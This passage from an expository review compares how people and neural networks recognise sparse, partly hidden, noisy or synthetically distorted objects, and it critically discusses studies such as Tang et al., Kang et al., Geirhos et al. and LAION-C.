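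Fu and colleagues changed the features that differ between the networks one at a time. Removing attention from Point Transformer did little harm, but removing downsampling made it much worse on sparse clouds. Downsampling repeatedly reduces the cloud to a quarter of its points, and each remaining point combines information from its neighbours. Adding it to DGCNN raised accuracy on the sparsest clouds from 48.6% to 82.9%. AlexNet's gradually widening view helped it find the hidden paths in much the same way.

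Fu and colleagues disturbed the objects' local shape by rebuilding them from Lego-like blocks. With the largest blocks, human accuracy fell to 66.8%. DGCNN's accuracy fell suddenly from 95.7% to 74.3%, which the researchers call brittle, though it was still above the human score. Point Transformer's accuracy declined gradually, as people's did.

Fu and colleagues also scrambled the parts of objects, which lowered human accuracy from 97.5% to between 70 and 75%. For each network, they had kept only the scrambled point clouds that it classified the same way as the originals, so its score on its own set would have been uninformative, the same selection problem as with the minimal crops. They therefore tested each network on the other's set. Point Transformer scored 64% on DGCNN's set, and DGCNN scored 74% on Point Transformer's. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that Point Transformer depends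 more on how the parts are arranged. But people also scored about 5 points lower on DGCNN's set, so perhaps half of the 10-point difference comes from the objects rather than the networks.

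## Partly hidden objects

The tests with fragments and sparse points leave out parts of an object, whereas in everyday scenes the missing parts are usually hidden behind something else. People perceive a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever covers it, which psychologists call amodal completion. For example, people see a dog behind a fence as one dog rather than a row of slices, even though they can't see the colour of the fur behind the slats.

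### The same pieces with and without a blot

The psychologist Albert Bregman published the best-known demonstration in 1981. He took several capital Bs and removed the parts that an irregular ink blot would cover. The remaining fragments look meaningless on a white page. When the blot is shown in black, the Bs become legible at once, although the fragments are the same.

The usual explanation is that some of a fragment's edges belong to the letter and others are only cuts where the blot covered it. If the blot is removed, the cuts look like part of the fragment's own outline, so the fragment seems to be a complete, odd shape. A visible blot (the occluder) lets the viewer attribute the cuts to it and see the letter as continuing behind it, even though no more of the letter is showing.

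Some of this ability appears early. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block until the infants lost interest. The researchers then removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at things that are new to them. Those who had seen the rod move from side to side looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had perceived one connected rod. Infants who had seen a stationary rod showed no such preference, even though its visible ends lined up. At that age, perceiving a partly hidden object as whole seems to depend on movement. Nearly all comparisons with networks use still pictures, which lack this cue.

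Many experiments delete parts of an object instead of covering them. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* does this with soft-edged blobs, which add few new edges, because its model could not tell whether an edge belonged to the object or to the occluder. Deletion tests how well an observer copes with incomplete information, but it removes the visible occluder that makes Bregman's letters legible. Results with deleted parts may therefore underestimate how well people recognise objects that are partly covered.

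### Recognising a tenth of an object

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, used 325 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. They made 40 versions of each picture, revealing random parts of it as if through small round holes. Twenty-one people saw the images for 25 to 150 milliseconds and chose one of the five categories, so guessing would score 20%. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible. People did better when a black surface with holes in it visibly covered the object than when the same kind of pieces appeared alone, as one would expect from Bregman's letters.

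Those scores come from trials in which a grey screen followed the image. In other trials, a noise pattern followed as a backward mask. The mask lowered accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest interval, but severely lowered it for partial objects at intervals up to 100 milliseconds. The same thing happened with visibly covered objects and with invented shapes nobody had seen before.

Tang and colleagues also used recordings from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, who had seen 25 of the objects for 150 milliseconds without a mask. Responses that distinguished one category from another arrived later for partial objects than for whole ones, and the delay depended on which parts were visible. At one electrode, the response peaked at 206 milliseconds for one version of an object and at 248 for another. They then showed the same partial images to 33 other people, with masks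 at various intervals. The mask tended to impair recognition more for images that had produced later brain responses. The correlation was 0.37, so delay accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the effect of masking. However, each delay came from a single noisy trial, which would weaken any correlation.

### From masking to recurrent processing

Tang and colleagues take these results as evidence that people need recurrent processing to recognise partial objects. The part of their case that rests on masking can be set out like this:

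1. A mask that follows an image by some tens of milliseconds leaves the first feedforward pass largely intact and cuts short the recurrent processing that comes after it.
2. At the same interval, a mask harms recognition of partial objects much more than recognition of whole ones.
3. This is not merely because partial objects are harder, so that any disturbance would cost more.
4. So recognising partial objects depends more on recurrent processing.

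Masking almost certainly impairs recognition more when objects are partly hidden. Tang and colleagues found this in several experiments, and Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) found it too in *Beyond core object recognition*, using pictures of a camel, a deer, a car and a motorcycle under black circles. Masking lowered people's accuracy when the circles covered 60% or 80% of the object, but had no significant effect when the object was uncovered.

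The effect of a mask on the brain is less certain. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) acknowledges that masks can also disrupt feedforward processing, but only at much shorter intervals than its experiments used. Rajaei and colleagues describe an older, purely feedforward account, in which the mask's signal travels along a fast channel and catches up with the object's signal in a slow one. They reject this account because the mask did not affect uncovered objects.

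That reply holds only if difficulty can't explain the difference. If a mask destroys the same share of the feedforward signal from every image, people might still name a whole horse, because it provides far more evidence than they need, but fail to name one that is nine-tenths missing. Masking would then hurt recognition of partial objects more than whole ones, even if recurrent processing played no part. The correlation with neural delay is some evidence against this explanation, because Tang and colleagues found it after allowing for the difficulty of the images, but the correlation is weak.

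Rajaei and colleagues provide better evidence on timing. They recorded the magnetic fields of 15 people's brains and trained a classifier to tell from them, millisecond by millisecond, which of two objects a person was seeing. For uncovered objects, this became possible after 79 milliseconds and worked best at 139. For objects that were 60% covered, the times were 123 and 199 milliseconds. Classifiers trained on uncovered objects tended to work on covered ones at later times, as if the same information had arrived late. If covering the objects had only weakened the signal, training on uncovered objects and testing on covered ones should have worked better than the reverse, but the researchers did not find this.

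When a mask followed the covered objects, the classifier could no longer distinguish them, and people categorised them less accurately. The drop in people's accuracy is better evidence that the information was gone. The classifier's failure is weak evidence by itself, because it also failed on unmasked objects that were 80% covered, which people could still categorise better than chance.

The delay is also uncertain evidence of how covering parts of an object differs from deleting them. Rajaei and colleagues give a delay of about 60 milliseconds for covered objects and about 100 for objects with deleted parts, taking the second figure from earlier recordings by Tang's group, and suggest that the lack of an occluder slows people down. But Tang and colleagues cite the same recordings for a delay of about 50 milliseconds. The two groups also used different objects and recording methods.

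Together, the masking and the delays make it likely that people need extra time to process partly hidden objects, but they don't establish what happens in that time. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* that such observations strongly suggest processing that is extended in time, but do not prove that it is recurrent.

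### Deeper networks instead of recurrent ones

Tang and colleagues supported their conclusion by testing models. They fitted a simple classifier to the activity of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, for whole objects, then tested it on partial versions of other objects. The model matched people on whole objects but did worse than they did whenever less than 40% of an object was visible. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and other CNNs gave similar results.

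They then added recurrent connections to one of AlexNet's last layers, where an image produces a list of 4,096 numbers. The connections form a Hopfield network, a kind of memory in which stored patterns are stable. Starting from the list $h_0$ for a partial object, the network repeatedly multiplies the current list by a fixed table of weights $W$ and applies a function $f$ that limits the values:

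$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1})$$

The researchers set $W$ so that the list for each whole object stops changing once the network reaches it. A list for a partial object tends to move towards one of these stored lists. Accuracy on partial objects rose to 57%, significantly higher than the original network's. Feeding in a mask after only two steps reduced accuracy to 37%, much as an early mask reduces people's accuracy.

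The comparison favoured the recurrent network in one respect, because its memory contained the whole versions of the objects in the test. Fine-tuning AlexNet on the same whole objects did not help it with small visible parts, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison doesn't show that recurrence as such was responsible. Three steps of the network amount to

$$h_3 = f(W f(W f(W h_0)))$$

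which is also the formula for a feedforward network of three layers with identical weights. Any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled in this way. Tang and colleagues concede the point, and say that they don't claim that every feedforward network must fail.

Rajaei and colleagues' model strengthens this objection. They report that a recurrent network matched people at recognising partly covered objects, while AlexNet did not. But their recurrent network is a 152-layer feedforward ResNet, which they redescribe as five layers with recurrent connections. It needed the equivalent of 13 recurrent steps to match people when 60% of the object was covered, and 43 steps at 80%. As evidence about machines, this shows that a very deep feedforward network can do the task, with some help from training the classifier that read its activity on objects with other amounts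 of covering.

Kang and colleagues tested the objection by training 23 networks to name both garments in pictures where one covered 50 to 75% of the other. Recurrent networks did better than feedforward networks with the same number of layers, but a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. Accuracy depended mainly on how many successive operations the network applied to the image, whether in separate layers or repeated steps, and improved little beyond eight operations. Recurrent networks still did far better than feedforward networks with the same number of weights.

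Recognising partly hidden objects therefore does not require recurrence, even though AlexNet failed at it. The conclusion that people use recurrence is better supported. The brain has a limited number of visual stages and many recurrent connections, so it is more likely to reuse the same stages during the extra 50 milliseconds than to pass through a hundred new ones.

### Recognising the thing in front first

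Kang and colleagues also looked for a specific way in which extra steps could help, which they call explaining away. If a network has already recognised the front garment, it can infer that this garment is hiding the sleeve of the one behind it, so it doesn't need to look for a sleeveless garment. People can do something similar with Bregman's letters when they can see the blot covering them.

Recurrent networks named the hidden garment more accurately when they had to name the front one first. The researchers then replaced a network's internal activity between its two answers with activity from the same network viewing a different front garment. Accuracy on the hidden garment fell, while accuracy on the front one barely changed. Feedforward networks also improved when an early layer had to name the front garment and a later layer the hidden one, so the sequence again matters more than the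 recurrence.

Kang and colleagues looked for the same effect in people by showing them a single object before each picture of two overlapping objects. People named the hidden object correctly 76.5% of the time when the preview had shown the object in front, and 72.5% when it had shown a random object. They also answered about 40 milliseconds sooner after seeing the front object. The result fits explaining away but supports it only modestly, because just 41 of 182 online participants passed the quality checks and the preview may have helped partly by showing people which object not to name.

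### Training and repair

Early CNNs were very bad at recognising partly covered objects. In *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition*, Chandler and Mingolla (2016) laid bars, blobs or random noise over photographs of toy animals, people, airplanes, trucks and cars. An ordinary CNN's accuracy fell rapidly to chance as they covered more of the picture. Training on covered pictures slowed the fall, but accuracy on heavily covered ones was still poor.

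Repairing the image first worked much better. Chandler and Mingolla's system identifies the occluder's pixels, removes them and fills the gap by spreading the surrounding colours into it. After this repair, a CNN recognised images with more than 81% of their pixels covered nearly as well as uncovered images. However, the researchers deliberately made the occluders easy to separate from the rest of the image, and they acknowledge that the method depends on this. Spreading colour also can't restore edges across a large gap, so the method suits scattered holes better than a single large object blocking the view.

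Kang and colleagues built a more ambitious repair network, which proposes a complete picture of the hidden garment and revises it over five steps. A classifier trained only on uncovered garments did almost as well on the repaired pictures as one trained on covered garments did on the unrepaired pictures. But the repairs were much worse when the hidden garment could be shifted or rotated, unless additional networks first reversed the shift or rotation. This suggests that recognising a hidden object is easier than reconstructing it.

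A network trained on partly covered images can also learn mostly to cope with the kind of covering it has seen. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on small photographs with a square patch over part of each one, then tested it on photographs with patches in colours taken from the picture itself. Accuracy was 61.6% after training without patches, 62.3% after training with black patches and 65.7% after training with coloured patches.

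### Real occluders, fences and stripes

Black circles and overlapping garments are poor substitutes for a crowded street. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, took objects from video in which other things really were in the way. Twenty people sorted them into 23 categories by clicking through a series of menus, at a pace of about 200 images an hour. The researchers fine-tuned the models on uncovered objects only. These are some of the accuracies:

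| Observer | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin (transformer), with blended training images | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Accuracy no longer fell close to chance, and the best transformer was within 3 points of people at every level. With 184 images per level, a 2.8-point gap is about five images, too few to establish that people were better. The human average also leaves out the two people who did worst. CompositionalNet, the only network in the table designed for hidden objects, came last. In their larger set of images, Kassaw and colleagues found that the networks that did best on uncovered objects also did best on covered ones, so general improvements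 had helped more than designs made for hidden objects.

The kind of occluder still mattered. Kassaw and colleagues report that diffuse occluders, such as fences and leaves with the object visible through the holes, can reduce networks' accuracy far more than people's, and that CNNs are affected most. Compared with a wall that hides the same area, a fence cuts the object into more pieces and adds more edges that don't belong to it.

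King and colleagues varied only the colour of the occluder. They covered half of each of 80 photographs with horizontal stripes that were black or matched a colour from the object or the background. People saw a striped picture and then a clear one, for 150 milliseconds each, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. The 165 people included in the results were right in 93.0% of trials without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with stripes in the object's colour and 85.5% with stripes in the background's colour. Among the striped conditions, only the difference between black and background colour was statistically reliable, so the results support King and colleagues' claim that matching colours impair performance only when the stripes match the background.

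The older CNNs showed the opposite pattern. ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet did worst with black stripes, which people most easily see as separate from the object, and best with stripes in the background's colour. Two of the three transformers weakly followed the human pattern, while the third, Swin, behaved like the CNNs. The networks had to choose among 1,000 labels, so their accuracies can't be compared with people's, but the direction of the effect can. People seem to separate an occluder from the object more easily when it is conspicuous, while for a CNN it may be just another strong pattern in the image.

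Some models have outperformed people at recognising objects behind artificial occluders. With enough layers, Rajaei and colleagues' network did slightly better than the average person, although people had seen each picture for only 34 milliseconds. The best models also equalled or beat the best human observers overall on LAION-C, a set of synthetic distortions that includes photographs covered with stickers or geometric shapes. On naturally hidden objects, Swin came close to human performance but did not exceed it. Swin dates from 2021, and Kassaw and colleagues' networks had all started from ImageNet training, so we can infer little from their results about web-scale models, which have seen far more photographs of partly hidden objects.

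## Noise, blur and new synthetic distortions

Noise and blur damage the whole picture, whereas a fence hides some parts of an object and leaves the rest clear. Experimenters can increase the damage in small steps until nobody recognises anything, and plot accuracy against damage. Researchers in Tübingen have compared people and networks this way since 2018. People did better than the first networks on nearly every kind of damage, but the best models now match or beat people on most kinds. The models' errors have not become humanlike to the same extent as their accuracy.

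### Twelve kinds of damage

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three ImageNet-trained CNNs (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on photographs altered in twelve ways. Two changed only the colours, and another turned the picture on its side or upside down. The rest included low contrast, blur, uniform noise and high-pass filtering, which keeps fine detail such as edges and removes everything coarser. They also included phase noise, which treats a picture as a sum of waves and shifts them relative to one another, breaking up its contours. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and there were 82,880 trials in total.

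The researchers made the noisy pictures by turning each photograph grey, cutting its contrast to 30% and adding a random number to every pixel. The width of the noise is the most a pixel can change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). People's accuracy barely changed up to a width of 0.1, then fell to 46% at 0.35. When the group repeated the experiment for its 2021 study, people scored below 20% at 0.6 and were guessing at 0.9.

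The human curve for blur has a similar shape. Blur strength is the standard deviation, in pixels, of the bell-shaped filter that averages each pixel with its neighbours. People got about half the pictures right at a strength of 7 and fewer than 20% at 15, and at 40 they were guessing.

The networks' accuracy fell much sooner on both. The study gives exact figures at one level of each distortion for another network, a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained on clean colour photographs from the 16 categories. Guessing would score 6.25%:

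| Test images | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, undamaged | 88.5% | 96.7% |
| Greyscale | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| Phase noise (90 degrees) | 57.4% | 23.3% |
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% |
| Uniform noise (width 0.35) | 45.6% | 6.2% |

At the blur strength where people got about half the pictures right, this network got about a fifth right. It was trained on only a fifth of ImageNet, so it may have been weaker than the three main networks. The main networks came fairly close to people on low contrast and phase noise, but they too did much worse than people on uniform noise and blur.

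The networks' wrong answers were lopsided too. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers that name category $i$. Entropy is 4 bits when an observer uses all 16 categories equally often and 0 when the observer always gives the same answer. People's answers stayed roughly evenly spread as the pictures got worse, but the networks came to favour a few categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, and under phase noise it favoured dogs and birds. Flattening a network's probabilities and then sampling from them could spread its answers more evenly, but the researchers found that this lowered its accuracy dramatically.

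They considered architecture, training data and training methods as possible causes. A ResNet-50 trained on one of the distortions beat people on that distortion, so the architecture was capable of the task, but the trained model was often no better on other distortions.

### From three networks to 52

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of how well vision models recognise corrupted images. It applies each type of corruption, such as noise or blur, at five strengths. A model trained only on ImageNet has seen few corrupted images, so a good score was evidence that it could generalise.

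Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, cite earlier research which found that some augmentations meant to make networks robust in general had worked only because they resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Most tests of this type also lacked human scores. People recognise nearly every clean photograph but may not do so when the photographs are badly damaged, so without those scores it was unclear how well a network should do.

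The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues supplied human scores for 17 test sets. Twelve used the distortions from 2018, and the others used sketches, edge maps, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The group compared these scores with those of its 52 models. The averages leave out the easiest level of each graded distortion and any level at which people scored below 20%. These are some of the results:

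| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (CNN) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (CNN) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student (CNN) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP came close to human accuracy, ViT-L exceeded it, and Noisy Student did so by a wide margin. All the models that closed the gap with people had trained on far more images than the million or so in ImageNet. The consistency of their errors with people's lagged behind their accuracy. ViT-L was 17 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but its errors were no more consistent with people's.

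The averages combine two different patterns. On twelve of the test sets, including uniform noise, low contrast and phase noise, the best models were more accurate than people, but the errors of more accurate models were no more humanlike. On the other five (blur, sketches, silhouettes, edge maps and cue-conflict images), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people.

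The difference may partly depend on whether the model or people are more accurate. A model that does worse than people can improve by learning to recognise images that they already recognise, which brings its pattern of right and wrong answers closer to theirs. Once it does better than people, many of its further gains will be on images that they get wrong, which creates new disagreements. If this explanation is right, the good results on the five test sets could fade as models improve.

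The group also tried to find out why CLIP's errors were the most humanlike. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so CLIP might have benefited from better ones. To test this, the researchers had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but the network became no more robust. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network did surprisingly badly on most distortions, so learning from captions was not enough either. Training set size doesn't explain CLIP's result, because Noisy Student was trained on nearly as many images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the transformer and caption training work in combination, though this does little to explain why the combination helps.

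### Noise and blur on the web

These models' high scores might show that they generalise well, or only that they have seen noise and blur before. Li and colleagues argue that the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data. They searched LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures that looked much like the test images.

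They designed LAION-C to replace it, with six distortions that they thought would be rare even on the web. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set and belong to 16 categories, some of which differ from the usual ones (for instance, butterfly, fruit, snake and musical instrument). There are 273 photographs per category, and each appears with every distortion at five strengths, for a total of 131,040 images. The distortions are these:

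- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the photograph with another picture of about the same average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the image sideways, separates the colour channels and lays horizontal lines on top.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the photograph as short, bent strokes, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- **Geometric shapes** scatters between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over the picture.
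- **Stickers** covers it with between 100 and 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** divides it into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and makes them alternately lighter and darker.

Li and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that LAION-C's images are less like those on the web than ImageNet-C's are. One is difficulty. Web-trained models all get similarly high scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores vary widely on LAION-C. This is weak evidence, because a distortion can be hard because it destroys information, even if it is familiar.

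The other is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the activity they produce in a network. It summarises each set by its average activity $\mu$ and by a table $\Sigma$ of how the units vary together:

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance from LAION's images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is better evidence, but it compares whole collections, so it can't rule out that some individual LAION pictures resemble the test images. LAION-C's Glitched distortion is based on a public program for making such images, so the web must contain at least some. It is therefore safer to describe LAION-C's distortions as "rarer than blur" than as "never seen".

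Removing all noisy and blurred images from the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings, would separate generalisation from familiarity more directly. LAION-C changes the test instead, which takes much less computation and also works for models whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students took part in the human experiment, and the researchers excluded one more for extreme tiredness. The students first practised on clean images and on distortions that were not in the test. In the test, they saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials.

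The researchers tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of the set. The next table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-02 is a vision transformer that learned by predicting missing parts of images, and the last column gives the highest score among the 18 models with separately listed results:

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | Highest model score |
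|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9% accuracy. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both higher than the average person's score. OpenAI and Google have long since replaced these two models. When GPT-4o misidentified a picture covered in stickers, it usually named something shown on the stickers.

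Many models scored so low that the distortions might have left too little information to identify the object. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions:

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
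| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0% at the highest strength of vertical lines, so even images that look unrecognisable often contain enough information to classify them. The researchers treat these scores as a ceiling for models that have not trained on the distortions, but the ceiling isn't strict, because a version of CLIP had already reached 98.6% on the checkerboard. The scores also don't show that the remaining information is about the object, and the researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned network probably relied partly on cues that no person would use.

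### Whether models now beat people

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. They compared the best with the best because an average over models would include many old ones. But the "best human observer" is a composite, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions, and about six people saw each one. The 55.2% in the table averages the best human score on each distortion, and those scores may come from six different people.

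Chance also affects the human scores more than the models' scores. Each person judged 300 images per distortion, so a score near 58% has a standard error of almost 3 points, and the best scorer of six people tends to have been lucky. The models judged over 21,000 images per distortion, so chance has little effect on their scores. The best person's 4-point lead on Mosaic is uncertain, and the half-point lead on Glitched is too small to indicate a real difference. However, the researchers could choose from dozens of models but only a handful of students, and a larger group might well have included someone better.

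Comparing one model with the average person supports a more modest claim than the headline, but the claim is better supported because the comparison avoids most of these problems. EVA-02 scored higher than the average person on all six distortions, including by 3 points on Mosaic and 42 on geometric shapes.

The size of EVA-02's overall lead depends on which distortions the researchers included. On Mosaic, Glitched and vertical lines together, EVA-02 averaged 63.3% and the best people 64.0%. Nearly all of its lead over them came from the other three distortions. The researchers chose the six from a larger pool, partly because these distortions challenged models, and set the highest strengths so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. A different six, or different strengths, might have changed the overall winner.

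The result is more impressive because people had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, instead of the 200 milliseconds of the 2021 study. That gave them time for recurrent processing and for a second look at different parts of the picture. Some people might have done better still with unlimited time, since recognition of minimal crops can keep improving for seconds, but the extra time would be unlikely to make up 40 points on the checkerboard.

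Background cues are a more serious problem. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%. A model that still answers correctly may, for example, have inferred a boat from the water around it. Li and colleagues think this happens with stickers and call it an unintended shortcut. They didn't test this directly, for example by blanking out the background or moving the objects to misleading ones. People could see the same backgrounds, so using them well is a real ability, but a different one from recognising a hidden object.

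Training on incomplete images could also explain the models' scores. EVA-02 and its relatives learned by filling in missing patches, and recognising a picture covered with shapes is a similar problem. But this training isn't enough by itself, because BEiT v2, a transformer that also learned from images with missing patches, scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, below even ResNet-50, and 43.8% on stickers. The checkerboard hides nothing, so neither missing patches nor backgrounds explain the models' lead there. The researchers suggest that transformers may benefit from processing light and dark patches separately.

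The models still made different errors from people. Error consistency with people reached only about 0.4, roughly the range found with older models in 2021. Li and colleagues infer that the newer models are more robust without being more humanlike. However, only one participant saw each image, so agreement between people cannot be calculated. It might also be low on images this hard, so LAION-C does not show how much of the difference is specific to models.

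### A scale of human difficulty

It is hard to compare results across distortions because their strengths have no common unit. Nothing makes a blur of 7 pixels equivalent to a particular width of noise. The difficulty score of Xu and colleagues puts the conditions in the 2021 data on a common scale. It starts from the logit of an accuracy $a$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

This is 0 at an accuracy of 50% and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The score of a distorted condition is then

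$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean logit, distorted} - \text{mean logit, undistorted}}{\text{standard deviation of logits, undistorted}}$$

The 28 human results on undistorted images have a mean logit of 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%) and a standard deviation of 0.28. Suppose four people look at photographs through artificial fog and get 70%, 75%, 75% and 80% right. Their logits are 0.85, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.39, with a mean of 1.11. The score for fog is (1.11 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. The score would be about −7.6 if everyone had got 50% right, and about −17 if everyone had performed at chance.

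The reference values never change, so the scale ranks conditions in the same order as their mean logit accuracy. Its main use is sorting the conditions into four bands, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. Conditions that look nothing alike, such as a moderate blur and a high-pass filter that leaves only thin edges, can have similar scores. The scale is based on the 200-millisecond viewing time of the 2021 experiment, so it measures difficulty at a glance, and an image in the far band might be easy for someone with more time.

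### Agreement in each band

Xu and colleagues measured agreement by error consistency and by shared wrong answers. In the near band, error consistency between people was about the same for every distortion, and people also tended to give the same wrong answers. A slightly distorted picture of an ambiguous object seems to mislead different people in the same way.

Both kinds of agreement declined in the far band, especially the sharing of wrong answers, and were lowest in the extreme band, where people were guessing. Contrast was an exception, because even at 5% contrast people agreed strongly on which images they could recognise, although they rarely gave the same wrong answers to the rest. It is less certain which distortion reduced agreement most, because the result depends on the levels compared. For uniform noise, for example, error consistency dropped sharply in the far band when all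 levels were included, but changed little between the two levels chosen to represent the near and far bands.

The pattern of human errors depended more on how hard an image was to recognise than on which distortion it had. Conditions in the same difficulty band had more similar error patterns than conditions in different bands, with an effect size of 0.60. The effect size for sharing the same distortion was only 0.16. Most studies average their results over all strengths of a distortion, and therefore combine different patterns of error.

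For 31 models, Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures of agreement with people and divided the result by the agreement between people on the same images. A value of 1 would mean that a model agrees with a person as well as another person does. The families ranked differently in the two bands:

| Band | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and CNNs higher than vision transformers |
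| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers higher than CNNs |

In the study, CNNs made more humanlike errors than transformers when image damage was mild, but transformers' errors were more humanlike when it was severe. Under severe blur and uniform noise, the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. The study's introduction states the opposite for both levels of damage, but its abstract, reported rankings and statistical tests support the order given here.

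A possible explanation is that mild damage leaves both texture and shape usable, so a CNN that relies on texture may often reach the same answers as a person who relies on shape. Severe damage removes fine texture before shape, leaving the CNN with little to use. This explanation fits the results, but Xu and colleagues did not test which cues the models used.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either. The vision-language models had trained on far more images than the CNNs, and the researchers counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. Misclassifying one model out of nine probably doesn't change the ranking. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and a captioning model called BLIP, so the results don't extend to the larger models that now answer questions about images.

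### Gradual and sudden failure

People may also differ from networks in how abruptly they fail. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, reanalysed the 2018 and 2021 data with a method from information theory. They treat an observer as a channel that receives the true category $X$ and returns an answer $\hat{X}$, sometimes the wrong one. An observer that confuses cats with dogs but never with trucks evidently treats the cat–dog error as cheap, so they estimate a cost $\rho$ for every confusion from how often it occurs. They then calculate the least information that the answers must carry about the category if the average cost is to stay below some limit $D$:

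$$R(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[\rho(X,\hat{X})] \le D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Plotting $R$ for every value of $D$ gives a curve. If it slopes gently and bends little, the observer can lose information gradually, with its errors becoming somewhat more serious. A steep slope and a sharp bend indicate an observer that copes up to some point and then fails suddenly.

Caglar and colleagues compared people with 18 models in 73 conditions. Most families of models had steeper and more sharply bent curves than people, even where accuracy was similar. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its curve bent almost twice as sharply. The curve for networks restricted to small regions of the image bent nearly 29 times as sharply as people's. This agrees with the lopsided answers Geirhos and colleagues saw in 2018, when a network shown very noisy images called nearly everything a bottle.

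Vision transformers were the exception, with a bend indistinguishable from people's. But they were the least humanlike family on another of the study's measures. More serious confusions should be rarer, and in people their frequency falls along a smooth exponential curve, with an average deviation of only 0.008. The deviation for vision transformers was 0.047, the largest of any family. Xu and colleagues also found transformers the least humanlike under mild damage but among the most humanlike under severe damage. Whether a model counts as humanlike therefore depends on the measure and the level of damage.

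## Ordinary photographs from a new source

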